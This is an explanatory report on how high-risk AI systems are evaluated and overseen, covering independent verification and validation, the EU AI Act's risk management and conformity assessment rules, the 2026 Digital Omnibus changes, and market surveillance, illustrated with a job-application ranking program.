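# Independent evaluation of high-risk AI systems under continuous risk management

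## Continuous risk management and independent evaluation: the basic terms

A high-risk AI system is one that a law subjects to special duties because of its use, for example in hiring, credit, policing or medical devices. Under the EU AI Act and some other laws, these duties include continuous risk management, which means the company behind the system must repeatedly identify, estimate, reduce and monitor its risks for as long as the system exists. Each round of this work depends on evaluation, which means testing the system and judging whether it performs as intended and whether its risks are acceptable. The people who built the system can usually evaluate it fastest, but they also have the most to lose from a bad result.

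Most of the terms used to discuss this problem predate modern AI. Some come from product safety and certification, and some from checking software for submarines and spacecraft.

### The risk management cycle

Risk management standards differ in detail, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds the same core stages in most of them: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation, with monitoring and record-keeping alongside. For an example of the roles involved, suppose a company sells a program that ranks job applications, and a warehouse operator uses it to decide whom to interview. The seller is the provider, because it puts the system on the market under its own name. The warehouse operator is the deployer, because it uses the system under its own authority.

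The provider starts by writing down what the program is for, who will use it and how much harm is tolerable. For example, it might decide that the program may wrongly reject at most 2% of the qualified applicants in any group. It should set this limit before testing, because afterward it could choose one that the results already meet.

Then it looks for hazards, the possible sources of harm. The program learned from past hiring decisions, and past recruiters disliked gaps in a work history, so it may rank people lower if they were ill or stayed home with children. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the next step as mapping the path from hazard to harm, then estimating its likelihood and severity. Here, a gap leads to a low rank, so the applicant gets no interview and loses the chance at the job. In a test with 1,000 qualified applicants who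 have gaps, the program rejects 100, so the likelihood is about 10%. The severity is a matter of judgement. Losing a chance at a job is serious, though less so than an injury.

Ten per cent is over the limit, so the engineers remove employment dates from the data and retrain the program. A new test gives 30 wrongful rejections in 1,000. This 3% is the residual risk, and it is still too high. The provider then tells deployers to have a recruiter read every rejected application that shows an employment gap. This second measure reduces the figure to 1.5%, so the provider can accept the risk and sell the program.

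A year later, the warehouse operator starts using the program for office jobs, where applicants have different histories, and its recruiters no longer have time to read the rejected applications. The 1.5% figure no longer describes what happens in practice. The provider will find this out only if it collects data from actual use, and the cycle then starts again.

ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for writers of safety standards, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Ziosi and colleagues contrast this with the broader definition in ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations, which treats risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives and so includes opportunities. The difference matters to the rejected applicant because, under the broader definition, a provider could list losing the warehouse contract as a risk and manage it carefully without asking what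 happens to the people the program ranks.

Estimating probabilities is the weak point of the cycle. Jackson and colleagues trace the classical method to a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety, which broke a catastrophic failure down into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined them. The method works where engineers can list in advance the ways a machine fails, which they mostly cannot do for a large language model working in an open-ended setting. A program that ranks job applications is far narrower, and a tester can count its errors, but the count depends on who applies. When an estimate rests less on counting and more on judgement, it matters more who makes it. Jackson and colleagues, who write mainly about catastrophic misuse of advanced AI, leave open who should build such risk models and who should check them.

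### Verification and validation

Software engineers divide evaluation into verification and validation. NASA's *IV&V Overview* sums up verification with the question "Are we building the product right?" and validation with "Are we building the right product?" The engineers' association IEEE makes the same distinction in its standard 1012. In the current edition (IEEE, 2025), verification checks whether the products of each development activity conform to the requirements for that activity, and validation checks whether the finished product satisfies its intended use and its users' needs.

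Suppose the specification for the ranking program requires it to agree with experienced recruiters in 90% of cases. A tester measures 92%, so the program passes verification. If those recruiters habitually turned away good workers with gaps in their employment histories, the program now repeats their mistake, and testing against the specification will not reveal it. Someone has to ask whether the specification was right for the use, and the person who wrote it is badly placed to do so because they have already decided that it was.

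"Verification" and "validation" each have a second meaning in product certification. *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2020) defines verification as confirming that a claim is true, and validation as confirming that it is plausible for a particular intended use. Anyone reading a certificate needs to know which meanings its issuer used.

### First, second and third parties

The same ISO/IEC vocabulary classifies evaluators by their relation to what they evaluate. A first party provides the object being evaluated. A second party has a user's interest in it, as the warehouse operator would if it tested the program before buying. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the object.

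An outside consultant who acts for the provider and under its control still performs a first-party evaluation. Regulators can count as second parties, because ISO/IEC classes those who enforce consumer protection law with others who represent users. Readers of a company's report therefore learn little from the word "external" unless they know who controlled the work.

Technical standards generally leave open who should carry out an evaluation. Under ISO's neutrality principle, drafters must write a standard so that a manufacturer, a purchaser or an independent body could apply it, without stating a preference among them. A provider can therefore comply fully with such a standard without an outside evaluation. Any requirement for one has to come from a legislator, a regulator or a customer.

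### The parts of independence

ISO/IEC defines independence as freedom from the control or authority of another person or organisation, and distinguishes it from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. For example, a laboratory that is free of the provider's control may still not be impartial, because it hopes for another contract from the provider.

Engineers who check critical software have a more detailed scheme. They call the practice independent verification and validation, or IV&V. One clear account is in the National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993), the work of an expert committee that reviewed how NASA checked the Shuttle's software. IEEE (2005), in an older edition of standard 1012, gives nearly the same three parts:

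- Technical independence: the evaluators took no part in development, form their own understanding of the problem and use their own tools. Where they must share a tool with the developers, they test the tool first, in case it hides the very errors they are looking for.
- Managerial independence: an organisation separate from the developers and their programme managers is responsible for the evaluation. The evaluators decide what to examine, by which methods and when, and which problems to pursue. They send their findings to the developers and to management at the same time, without asking the developers' approval.
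- Financial independence: someone outside the development organisation controls the evaluators' budget, so that nobody can divert the money when the project runs late.

For any evaluator, one can ask who employs them, who directs their work, who pays, who chooses the methods and who may publish the findings. The engineering scheme covers the last question only in part, since it guarantees that findings reach the programme's managers but does not cover release to the public. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) fills this gap for AI. It defines independent evaluators as those who can exercise judgement over methods and interpretation, and communicate their findings, without undue influence from the developers or from whoever supplies the computers and model access that the tests need.

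An evaluator can have one kind of independence and lack another. The safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center had managerial independence because it reported to the centre's director, outside the Shuttle programme, but the programme provided part of its funding for this work. IEEE describes five common arrangements and grades each on all three kinds of independence.

| Form | Arrangement | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
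|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation evaluates | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | A separate team evaluates but reports to the main contractor, which also runs development | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | Separately managed and funded evaluators work beside the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Internal | The developer's own staff evaluate, preferably people who did not build the system | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
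| Embedded | The developer's staff work beside the team and check that it follows procedures | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

The grades are expert judgements about organisational structure, and experts disagree. IEEE calls the modified form financially rigorous because the evaluators have a separate budget. The National Research Council concluded that the same form lacks complete technical and managerial independence because evaluators and developers take their direction and funding from one organisation. Neither document includes measurements of whether the higher grades catch more errors. The nearest thing to evidence is testimony from US Air Force representatives, who told the Council's committee that independent teams had found errors that would otherwise have been missed, and that the mere presence of a capable team made developers more careful. They were describing the Air Force's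 own practice and had no comparison group.

Full separation is expensive, so its users reserve it for the highest-risk systems. IEEE associates the classical form with software whose failure could cause deaths, mission failure, or large social or financial losses. NASA's *Software Independent Verification and Validation* requires IV&V for all projects in the agency's top category and for second-category projects in its higher payload risk classes. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration applied similar reasoning to AI. Its *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024) states that outside evaluation "may be necessary for the riskiest systems" and treats the developer's own assessments as material for outside evaluators to check.

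### Competence, access and distance

Independence is easy to confuse with competence and access, which an evaluator also needs. Competence is the skill to find problems, and access is the ability to see the system, its data and its records. A retired judge with no ties to the provider may be independent but unable to tell whether the ranking program is biased. A skilled statistician who receives only the provider's summary figures would find it almost as hard. The provider's own engineers have the skill and access but are not independent. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) counts access to relevant material as an advantage of self-assessment.

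An institution can contribute skilled work to an evaluation without controlling it. Adan and colleagues describe a joint test of AI agents in 2025 by government AI safety institutes from several countries. Kenyan researchers built new test tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, which took expertise. According to the published reports, a lead institute ran those tasks, and the scoring and analysis followed the leads' framework. Across twelve African evaluation projects, Adan and colleagues found that evaluators with authority over a test's design, but not over the resources to run it, never had more than partial independence. They concede that this result follows partly from their definitions, which count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence.

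Continuous risk management makes independent evaluation harder. For a single evaluation before sale, a provider can hire evaluators who don't know the system and give them three months to learn it. A provider that updates its program every few weeks needs evaluators who already know how it works and where it failed last time. The Air Force had also found that the farther evaluators were from the developers' daily work, the longer their findings took to arrive. If a finding arrives after the next update, it applies to a version that has already been replaced. The National Research Council considered the constant exchange between evaluators and developers during software development to be the greatest value of independent evaluation.

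But closeness also causes problems. Evaluators inside the company face pressure from colleagues, which can delay bad news, and the National Research Council warned that embedded teams may approve a faulty group decision without realising it. Honest and able people also miss errors in work they know well. NASA reports that problems on the Shuttle and the International Space Station were found well into operations, although its best engineers had worked on both, and that new tools and perspectives kept revealing more. NASA is arguing for its own programme here, but an agency has little reason to invent its own oversights.

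Evaluators can work alongside the developers every day while another organisation employs and pays them, as in the integrated form. Even classical teams usually keep a close working relationship with the developers. Daily contact does weaken the evaluators' technical independence, meaning their fresh viewpoint, because someone who attends every design meeting comes to share the assumptions made there, whoever employs them. Replacing the evaluators from time to time would restore the fresh viewpoint, but the newcomers would have to learn the system.

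Outside evaluators, by contrast, have to keep renewing their access. Every project in the African sample that relied on other people's infrastructure faced a time limit, because model credits expired, computing grants ended, or joint exercises closed. An evaluator with temporary access can judge one version of a system, but the provider's risk management duty covers every version.

### Substantive and procedural review

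A provider can complete the risk management cycle every quarter without ever changing anything. A review is procedural if it only records that it took place, and substantive if it can change the system or stop its use. To tell which kind a particular review is, one can ask whether its findings could have changed the decision and who had the power to act on them.

In the ranking program example, one reviewer confirms that the risk team met in March, filled in its table of hazards and signed it. None of this evidence depends on how the program behaves, so the review would have come out the same even if the program had rejected every applicant with a gap. Another reviewer runs 1,000 fresh applications, finds that wrongful rejections have risen from 1.5% to 4%, and sends the figure to a manager who can suspend sales. This second review passes, but it would fail if the figure went only to a committee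 that could comment but not suspend sales, or if it arrived a week after the provider had shipped the new version, when nobody could withdraw it.

Checks on procedure are useful because, according to the National Research Council, good products are hard to maintain without a good process, and examining a product exhaustively is too expensive. The Council objected to reviewing process alone, since nobody can know beforehand every issue that such a review should cover. It added that cursory monitoring gives little assurance against design errors or failure in unusual conditions. Embedded evaluators are especially prone to this weakness because, as IEEE describes them, they have no specific task of assessing the solution independently or running independent tests.

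The second half of the test, about power, requires care with the word "decision". In certification, ISO/IEC distinguishes the review of the evidence from the decision on whether the product meets the stated requirements. That decision is separate from the decision to sell the product. An evaluator who can refuse a certificate has real power if the law forbids sale without one, but the refusal may have no effect if the certificate is optional.

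The number of problems found is a poor measure of whether a review is substantive. IEEE points out that a low count can mean careful development, weak evaluation or both. A review that finds nothing may still be substantive, provided that a bad result would have reached someone able to act. To judge that afterwards, an outsider needs an audit trail that records what the evaluators tested and found, who received the findings and when, and what the recipients then decided.

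The dates in such a trail deserve particular attention. The National Research Council advised widening the scope of evaluation when errors would be costly, changes were large and deadlines were critical, regardless of expense. It also observed that critical deadlines and tight budgets can lead managers to cut evaluation instead.

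## The EU AI Act: continuous duties, mostly checked by the provider itself

The EU AI Act legally requires providers of high-risk AI systems to follow the risk management cycle. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules take effect in stages, and those for high-risk systems do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a second law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the high-risk rules and changed some of the arrangements for checking compliance.

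Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses for which AI can be high-risk, including biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement. A program that ranks job applications falls under employment. AI can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift, or is itself a regulated product, such as some medical software.

*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) explains that systems in the Annex III areas are exempt from the duties if they pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task and do not materially influence decisions. The provider itself judges whether its system qualifies, so it carries out the first evaluation under the Act, which decides whether the other duties apply. According to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*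 (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, the provider must document this judgement before sale, and national authorities can ask to see it.

### Article 9, paragraph by paragraph

Article 9 requires continuous risk management. Paragraph 1 of the consolidated version, in the European Commission's *Article 9*, requires the provider to set up, document and maintain a risk management system.

Paragraph 2 defines this system as a continuous process over the whole life of the AI system, with regular review and updating. It has four steps:

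- identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended;
- estimate and evaluate the risks of intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse;
- evaluate further risks that come to light through post-market monitoring;
- adopt measures against the risks from the first step.

Paragraph 5 requires the provider to reduce all the risks covered by paragraph 2 through design, as far as technically feasible. This largely prevents a provider from analysing misuse without acting on it, which the fourth step would allow if read alone.

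Paragraph 3 limits the duty to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. If the warehouse operator cuts its recruiting staff and nobody reads the rejected applications any more, the provider cannot reverse the cut, but it can warn its customers that the program is not safe to use without that reading. Paragraph 4 also requires the provider to consider how its measures interact. For instance, removing employment dates from the data protects applicants with career gaps but may make the ranking less accurate, and the Act also requires accuracy.

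Paragraph 5 requires the provider's measures to be such that the residual risk, both from each hazard and from the system overall, "is judged to be acceptable". It doesn't specify who makes that judgement or what level of risk would be too high. Under the paragraph, the provider should first remove or reduce risks through design, then add controls for those that remain, and also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

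Under paragraphs 6 to 8, the provider must test the system to find the most suitable measures and to make sure that the system performs consistently and meets the Act's requirements. It may test in real-world conditions. It must test as appropriate during development and always before sale, using metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand. The 2% limit on wrongful rejections in the ranking program is one such threshold. A provider can choose a lenient threshold, because the Act requires only that the threshold suit the system's intended purpose.

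These testing dates all fall before sale. Afterwards, the provider must keep reviewing risks and analysing data from actual use, but Article 9 sets no interval for the reviews and does not expressly require repeat testing. If the provider retrains its program, it is developing it again, so the testing duty presumably returns. Otherwise, the provider could satisfy Article 9's wording by studying complaints and usage figures.

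Paragraph 9 requires the provider to consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. Paragraph 10 allows providers that already run risk management procedures under other EU laws to combine them with the one required here.

None of Article 9's ten paragraphs requires the evaluators to be separate from the developers. The engineers who built the ranking program may set the 2% limit, run the test, judge the remaining 1.5% acceptable and sign each later review. This is less separation than in the embedded form, the least independent in IEEE's scheme.

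### Who checks before sale

Separation could still come from the conformity assessment, which a system must pass before anyone sells or uses it. Article 43 sets out several routes, and which one applies depends mainly on why the system is high-risk.

| System | Who assesses it before sale | Outside surveillance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8 (employment, education, law enforcement and others) | The provider | None |
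| Biometrics, with harmonised standards fully applied | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers | Only with a notified body |
| Biometrics, with standards missing or not fully applied | A notified body | Periodic audits |
| Regulated products in Annex I, Section A (toys, lifts, medical devices and others) | Depends on the law for that product | Periodic audits if a notified body is involved |
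| Regulated products in Annex I, Section B (vehicles, aircraft, machinery) | Depends on the law for that product | Depends on the law for that product |

Point 4 of Annex III covers employment, so the provider of the ranking program must use internal control, whether or not it has followed any standard.

The provider of a biometric system, such as one that recognises faces or infers emotions, can choose internal control if it has applied harmonised standards in full. Applying common specifications, which the Commission can adopt where standards are lacking, has the same effect. According to the text of Article 43 on Springlex, a site that reproduces EU laws, the provider needs a notified body if, for example, common specifications exist that it has not applied, or if the EU has published a standard with a restriction, in which case the requirement covers only the restricted part. The provider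 may pick any notified body, but for systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, a market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

### A single assessment or continuing surveillance

Under Annex VI, the *Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*, the provider assesses its own compliance and does not submit a report to an outside body for approval. It verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines its technical documentation to assess whether the AI system complies, and checks that development and post-market monitoring match that documentation.

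The European Commission's *Annex VII* involves a notified body from the start. The provider applies to it with the documentation for its quality management system and for each AI system that the quality system covers. The notified body decides whether the quality system is adequate and then examines the AI system's technical documentation. Where relevant, it has full access to the provider's training, validation and testing data. It can demand more evidence or further tests, and it must carry out tests itself if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. It can also obtain access to the trained model and its parameters, but only on a reasoned request and after other reasonable means have proved insufficient.

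The notified body then issues a certificate or gives detailed reasons for refusing one. If the problem is the training data, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. The provider cannot sell the system without the certificate.

Annexes VI and VII differ more after sale. Under point 5 of Annex VII, the notified body carries out periodic audits to check that the provider still applies its quality management system. It may visit the places where the provider designs and tests its systems, and may test certified systems again. Jacobs and colleagues point out that Annex VI has no equivalent. It requires only a one-time assessment of the quality management system, including its arrangements for post-market monitoring.

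They give two reasons why one assessment is not enough for AI. First, some systems keep learning and may get worse, and others are too opaque to predict, so an assessor also has to examine how the organisation deals with unexpected behaviour. Second, an assessor can tell only over time whether the organisation follows its own written procedures. An assessor who examined the ranking program before sale would find a sensible instruction that recruiters must read every rejected application with a gap, but could not tell whether the provider would notice a year later that recruiters had stopped.

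Providers under internal control must still carry out the continuous duties of Article 9, but no outsider regularly checks whether they do. Assessment by a notified body under Annex VII does not guarantee a thorough check either, because the annex sets no interval for the audits and makes the additional tests optional. The body could mostly read procedures and seldom run the system, a weakness the National Research Council saw in reviews of process alone.

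### How independent notified bodies are

Article 31 requires a notified body to be independent of the provider it assesses, of that provider's competitors and of anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors may not help to design, develop or market high-risk AI systems, or do anything else that could conflict with their independence of judgement, such as consultancy. BSI (2026), a certification company that is a notified body for medical devices and other products, summarises four of the article's paragraphs as independence, impartiality, integrity and competent staff.

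These rules give assessors a good deal of technical and managerial independence. The assessors took no part in development, can run their own tests, and reach their own decision. Financial independence is weaker, because the provider usually chooses and pays the notified body. Jacobs and colleagues report that other scholars have criticised the Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies that have contracts with the companies they assess. As a safeguard, the provider must declare in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body. This prevents it from applying to several at once and keeping the most lenient decision.

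Notified bodies also have supervisors. National authorities designate them, and a body usually proves its competence through accreditation by a public accreditation body, which assesses and monitors it. This gives notified bodies a reason to be careful that doesn't depend on pleasing their clients. Four employees of the German Accreditation Body wrote the Jacobs article, though they did so in their own names.

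### Changes after the first assessment

Providers update their software constantly, and repeating the whole conformity assessment each time would be impractical. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment only after a substantial modification. VDE, a German engineering association that also certifies products, explains that changes the provider determined and documented in advance do not count as substantial modifications. Jacobs and colleagues add that the duty to reassess applies even if nobody sells the modified system again and its current deployer keeps using it.

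The provider of the ranking program might state in its first assessment that it will retrain the program every three months on new applications, keep the same kinds of input, and release a new version only if that version wrongly rejects at most 2% of qualified applicants in each group. The provider could then retrain within those limits for years without another conformity assessment. The exemption would not cover adding an analysis of video interviews. The value of the exemption depends on how precise the plan is. An assessor would learn almost nothing from a promise to "improve accuracy from time to time", which would cover almost any change.

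Under Annex VII, the provider must tell the notified body about any intended change that could affect the system's compliance or purpose. The notified body then decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. Under internal control, the provider writes the plan, approves it, and later decides whether a change fits the plan. The provider has an interest in finding that a change is not substantial, because a substantial change means more work and perhaps a delayed release. The European Commission has announced guidelines on what counts as a substantial modification, which should give providers less discretion in these decisions.

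Some of the most serious changes would not trigger a new assessment under either procedure. The recruiters' lapse at the warehouse is one example, because nobody had touched the program. Wrongful rejections could also rise if a nearby factory closed and a different group of people began to apply. The Act relies on post-market monitoring and the reviews under Article 9 in such cases. Annex VII's periodic audits give an outsider a chance to notice that this monitoring has failed, but internal control includes no such audits.

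### Regulated products: the critique and the final text

Under Article 43(3), the provider of AI in a regulated product follows the procedure in the law for that product. Most of these laws use standard procedures, called modules, which EU legislators designed for ordinary goods. In one common combination, a notified body examines a specimen of the product, and the manufacturer then makes sure that later units match it. This works well for gas heaters, since units of the same model should be identical, but less well for software, which the provider may keep changing after selling it.

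Jacobs and colleagues mapped which modules apply to which products and found that many modules include no audit or surveillance of the quality management system. The 2024 version of the Act gave notified bodies access to data, tests and, if necessary, the model, but did not add a quality-system assessment where the product law had none.

Their article addresses the Omnibus as the Commission proposed it. The journal accepted the article in March 2026 and published it on 17 July, a week before the final regulation appeared in the Official Journal. The proposal would have added an assessment of the quality management system but removed the notified body's powers over data, tests and models. Where a product law relied on quality assurance alone, an assessor could then have approved the organisation without examining the AI system. The article objects that this would reverse the old weakness,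 in which an assessor might examine the system but not the organisation, and argues that both examinations are necessary.

BSI raised a similar objection, warning that bias and gaps in datasets might go undetected. BSI has a commercial interest, because notified bodies earn money from assessments. The accreditation body's staff work in the same system but do not sell assessments to providers. Readers can easily check the objection against the proposed wording without having to trust either organisation.

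The final text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), removes the problem. The new Article 43(3) applies points 3 and 5 of Annex VII, so the notified body must assess and approve the quality management system and then audit it periodically. It also keeps the powers over data, tests and models from points 4.3 to 4.5. On paper, AI in a regulated product that goes through a notified body will receive more continuing outside attention than the ranking program. Article 43(3) omits point 4.7, under which the notified body assesses changes to the AI system, so assessors will have to rely on the product law and the general rule on substantial modifications for those changes.

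Other criticisms in the article still apply:

- AI in a regulated product is high-risk only if the product law requires a third-party assessment. That law may require none for a simple product, although adding AI could make the product more dangerous. Jacobs and colleagues also found that most custom-made medical devices escape the AI Act's high-risk duties in this way, including some in the highest risk class. The Omnibus did not change this basic test.
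- Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid a notified body by applying harmonised standards. The final text keeps this option, on condition that the manufacturer also applies harmonised standards or common specifications covering all of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A manufacturer that takes it has no outside surveillance.

Jacobs and colleagues argued that the AI in a toy can be high-risk even if the manufacturer can avoid third-party assessment by following standards. On the opposing reading, the law does not "require" an assessment that the manufacturer can avoid, so the AI is not high-risk. They rejected this reading because it would leave part of Article 43(3) with nothing to apply to. The final recitals support them, since they describe products that contain high-risk AI and still use the route through standards.

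The Omnibus also moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B, so Article 9 and Article 43 no longer apply directly to AI in machines. According to the recitals, the laws for Section B products will in due course incorporate requirements that correspond to the Act's. For products that remain in Section A, the Commission must adopt rules by 2 August 2027 specifying where the Act's requirements may be limited because a product law already gives equal or better protection. These rules may limit Article 9, among other provisions.

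### When the Commission becomes responsible for the assessment

The Omnibus gave the AI Office, a part of the Commission, exclusive supervision of some systems of large technology companies. Under Article 75, these are systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose AI model and systems that belong to very large online platforms or search engines. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can perform many kinds of tasks. The first group excludes, among others, AI in regulated products and systems that law enforcement authorities provide.

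Under Article 75(1e), the AI Office is responsible for the conformity assessment of such a system if it is high-risk and Article 43 requires a third party to assess it. Biometrics is the only area in Annex III where a third-party assessment can be required, so the main candidates are systems such as an emotion-recognition service that a company builds on its own model. If the same company builds a program that ranks job applications, the AI Office supervises the program, but the company still does the conformity assessment itself under internal control.

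The Commission "shall entrust" these assessments to notified bodies, which act on its behalf. The proposal had read "may entrust", and BSI had asked for a more predictable role. The provider pays the notified body directly. If the body performs badly, the Commission can withdraw the task with immediate effect.

In an ordinary Annex VII assessment, a provider can reward a lenient notified body by hiring it again. Here, a notified body that wants more work also has to satisfy the Commission, although the provider still pays it. How much this helps depends on who selects the body. BSI criticised the proposal for lacking selection criteria, and the final Article 75(1e) contains none. The provider loses most of its influence if the Commission makes its own choice, but the arrangement will differ little from the ordinary one if the Commission routinely accepts the provider's suggestion.

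### The new dates and the shortage of assessors

The duties for Annex III systems, including Article 9, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. In the recitals, the legislators attribute the postponement to late standards and to delays in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment. The final regulation sets fixed dates. BSI had opposed an earlier plan to make the dates depend on when standards became available, because companies and assessors would not have known when to be ready.

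The Act will cover a system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception, and their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A company that sells its ranking program to private employers in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules for as long as it avoids significant design changes. This gives it a reason to put off improvements that continuous risk management should encourage.

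Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their national authorities under the Act, and *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most were behind schedule a week before the deadline. In October, Taylor (2025) reported in *Euro Roundup* that Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, had warned that a shortage of organisations able to review AI devices could hinder the Act. In its Omnibus proposal, the European Commission acknowledged delays in designating conformity assessment bodies.

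The Council and Parliament agreed on the Omnibus in May 2026. Team-NB responded that designation could begin only after further implementing rules at EU and national level, perhaps in early 2027. That would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and then assess the devices that need them. Team-NB expected bottlenecks and "a failed implementation" for medical devices if policy did not change. It represents organisations that want an easier designation process, so its forecast may be somewhat pessimistic, but the Commission and the legislators acknowledged the same delays.

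The Omnibus contains two remedies. First, where a product law allows it, a body can apply once for designation under both that law and the AI Act. Second, notified bodies that already work under product laws may temporarily assess high-risk AI if the authorities have checked their independence, impartiality, integrity and staff competence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

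Both remedies have limits. BSI notes that some product laws, including the one for medical devices, do not provide for a single application. It also notes that authorities checked whether the staff of medical notified bodies could assess medical devices before the AI Act existed. The interim permission may also end too early. According to the recitals, it lasts for 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would expire about six months before the duties for regulated products begin. A body that applies close to the January deadline could still be waiting for its designation when providers need it most.

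A notified body may assess only the types of AI system in its designation. The new Annex XIV lists codes for these types, covering product groups, biometrics and technologies, such as systems that process text, images or structured data. A particular provider will therefore have fewer notified bodies to choose from than the total number suggests. The annex has no code for employment, education or the other uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, because those uses fall under internal control, which doesn't involve a notified body.

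### Market surveillance authorities

The main outside check on the ranking program is the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act after sale. In Germany this is the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), the federal regulator for networks such as electricity and telecommunications. It has had this role since 29 July 2026, almost a year after the EU's deadline, and it also receives complaints about AI systems.

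A market surveillance authority can demand documents, inspect premises and order a company to correct a fault. It can also restrict a system, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The AI Office has the same powers over the systems it supervises, and the Omnibus describes them in detail. Its officials may enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms during an inspection. The Office can also order a company to give access to its AI system and preserve data. If the company refuses to cooperate, the Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover.

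Unlike internal reviewers, these authorities can act on their findings by taking a product off the market against the provider's will. They are also independent of the provider in every important respect, including pay. But they rely on someone giving them a reason to investigate, because internal control does not require the provider to submit its assessment for their approval, and the law sets no schedule for regular inspections.

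A complaint is one such reason, but a rejected applicant cannot tell from her own case that the program turns away 4% of qualified people with gaps in their work history and a much smaller share of the rest. An equality body is better placed to find such a pattern. Under the amended Article 77, public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority, which must request it from the provider or deployer where necessary. The documentation will help them only if the provider measured the right things and kept the results.

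### The dispute over self-assessment

According to recital 125 of the Act, professional certifiers have experience in product safety, and AI systems outside that field pose different kinds of risk. The recital therefore limits outside assessment of these systems to those used for biometrics, at least in an initial phase.

This argument is stronger than it may look, because a laboratory that can judge whether a lift's door sensor fails once in a million uses has no special ability to judge whether a hiring program treats disabled applicants fairly. Jacobs and colleagues, though critics, make the related point that procedures suited to finding manufacturing hazards may miss hazards to fundamental rights. A certificate from an assessor who does not understand the problem could be worse than none, because employers would trust it.

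The limited supply of assessors also supports the legislators' choice. If Team-NB is right that there may be too few for medical AI alone, requiring outside assessment of every hiring, education and credit system would have created a long queue. The cost would have been hardest on small providers. The EU also eased their internal requirements, and the Omnibus now lets all small and medium-sized enterprises without partner or linked companies meet parts of the quality-management requirements in a simplified way. Providers that often update their programs also cannot easily wait for an outsider to approve each change.

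However, the rules partly cause the shortage. Certification companies train AI assessors when they expect customers, and the Act creates no demand for outside assessors of hiring systems. BSI says it is already investing in AI expertise but warns that uncertainty about the dates discourages such investment. If the EU waits for enough experienced assessors before requiring outside assessment, it may wait indefinitely. The shortage is a better reason to phase in outside assessment than to keep self-assessment permanently.

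The cost argument is also weaker against surveillance than against certification before sale. Periodic audits don't have to delay a release, and one quality management system can cover many AI systems, so a single audit can examine the procedures behind all of them. The EU accepted this reasoning for regulated products when it added point 5 of Annex VII to Article 43(3), but it left Annex VI unchanged. A ranking program can affect thousands of applicants a year. Recital 125's concern about inexperienced certifiers does not justify the lack of regular outside checks on whether the company still monitors the program's results.

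Neither side has shown how many faults each arrangement catches. Jacobs and colleagues compared legal texts, BSI argued from its experience as an assessor, and no high-risk system has yet gone through either procedure as a binding requirement. The legal analysis shows that internal control lacks regular outside surveillance, but it cannot show how often providers will neglect their duties as a result, or whether notified bodies, which those providers choose and pay, would do much better.

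The Commission can extend outside assessment without a new law. VDE explains that Article 43(6) allows it to require assessment by notified bodies for other uses in Annex III when the provider has not applied harmonised standards or common specifications. For hiring systems, the Commission would also have to add a code to Annex XIV, and the member states would have to find bodies competent to receive that code.

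## European standards, technical files and logs: what the record must show

A market surveillance authority that investigates the ranking program will usually start months after the events, so its officials have to rely on documents to learn how the provider chose a limit and read the test results. The AI Act requires the provider to keep technical documentation that describes the system and its tests and includes a plan for monitoring the system after sale. The system must also be able to produce logs, which are automatic records of what it does. European standards turn these duties into procedures that engineers and managers can follow, and the first of these standards gained legal recognition in October 2026.

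### Technical documentation

Article 11 requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before sale and to keep it up to date. According to the text in VdA's *AI Act User Friendly Version*, a law firm's edition of the Act as it stood in 2024, the documentation must demonstrate that the system complies and give authorities and notified bodies what they need to check this. Annex IV sets the minimum contents. For the ranking program they include:

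- its intended purpose, its version and how that version relates to earlier ones;
- the main design choices, what the program optimises for, and the provider's assumptions about the people it will rank;
- where the training data came from, and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned them;
- the test procedures, test data and metrics, including metrics for potentially discriminatory effects, with test logs and with reports that the responsible people have dated and signed;
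- the program's accuracy for particular groups, its foreseeable unintended outcomes, and why the chosen metrics suit it;
- changes that the provider planned in advance, and relevant changes it made later;
- a description of the risk management system and of the monitoring after sale.

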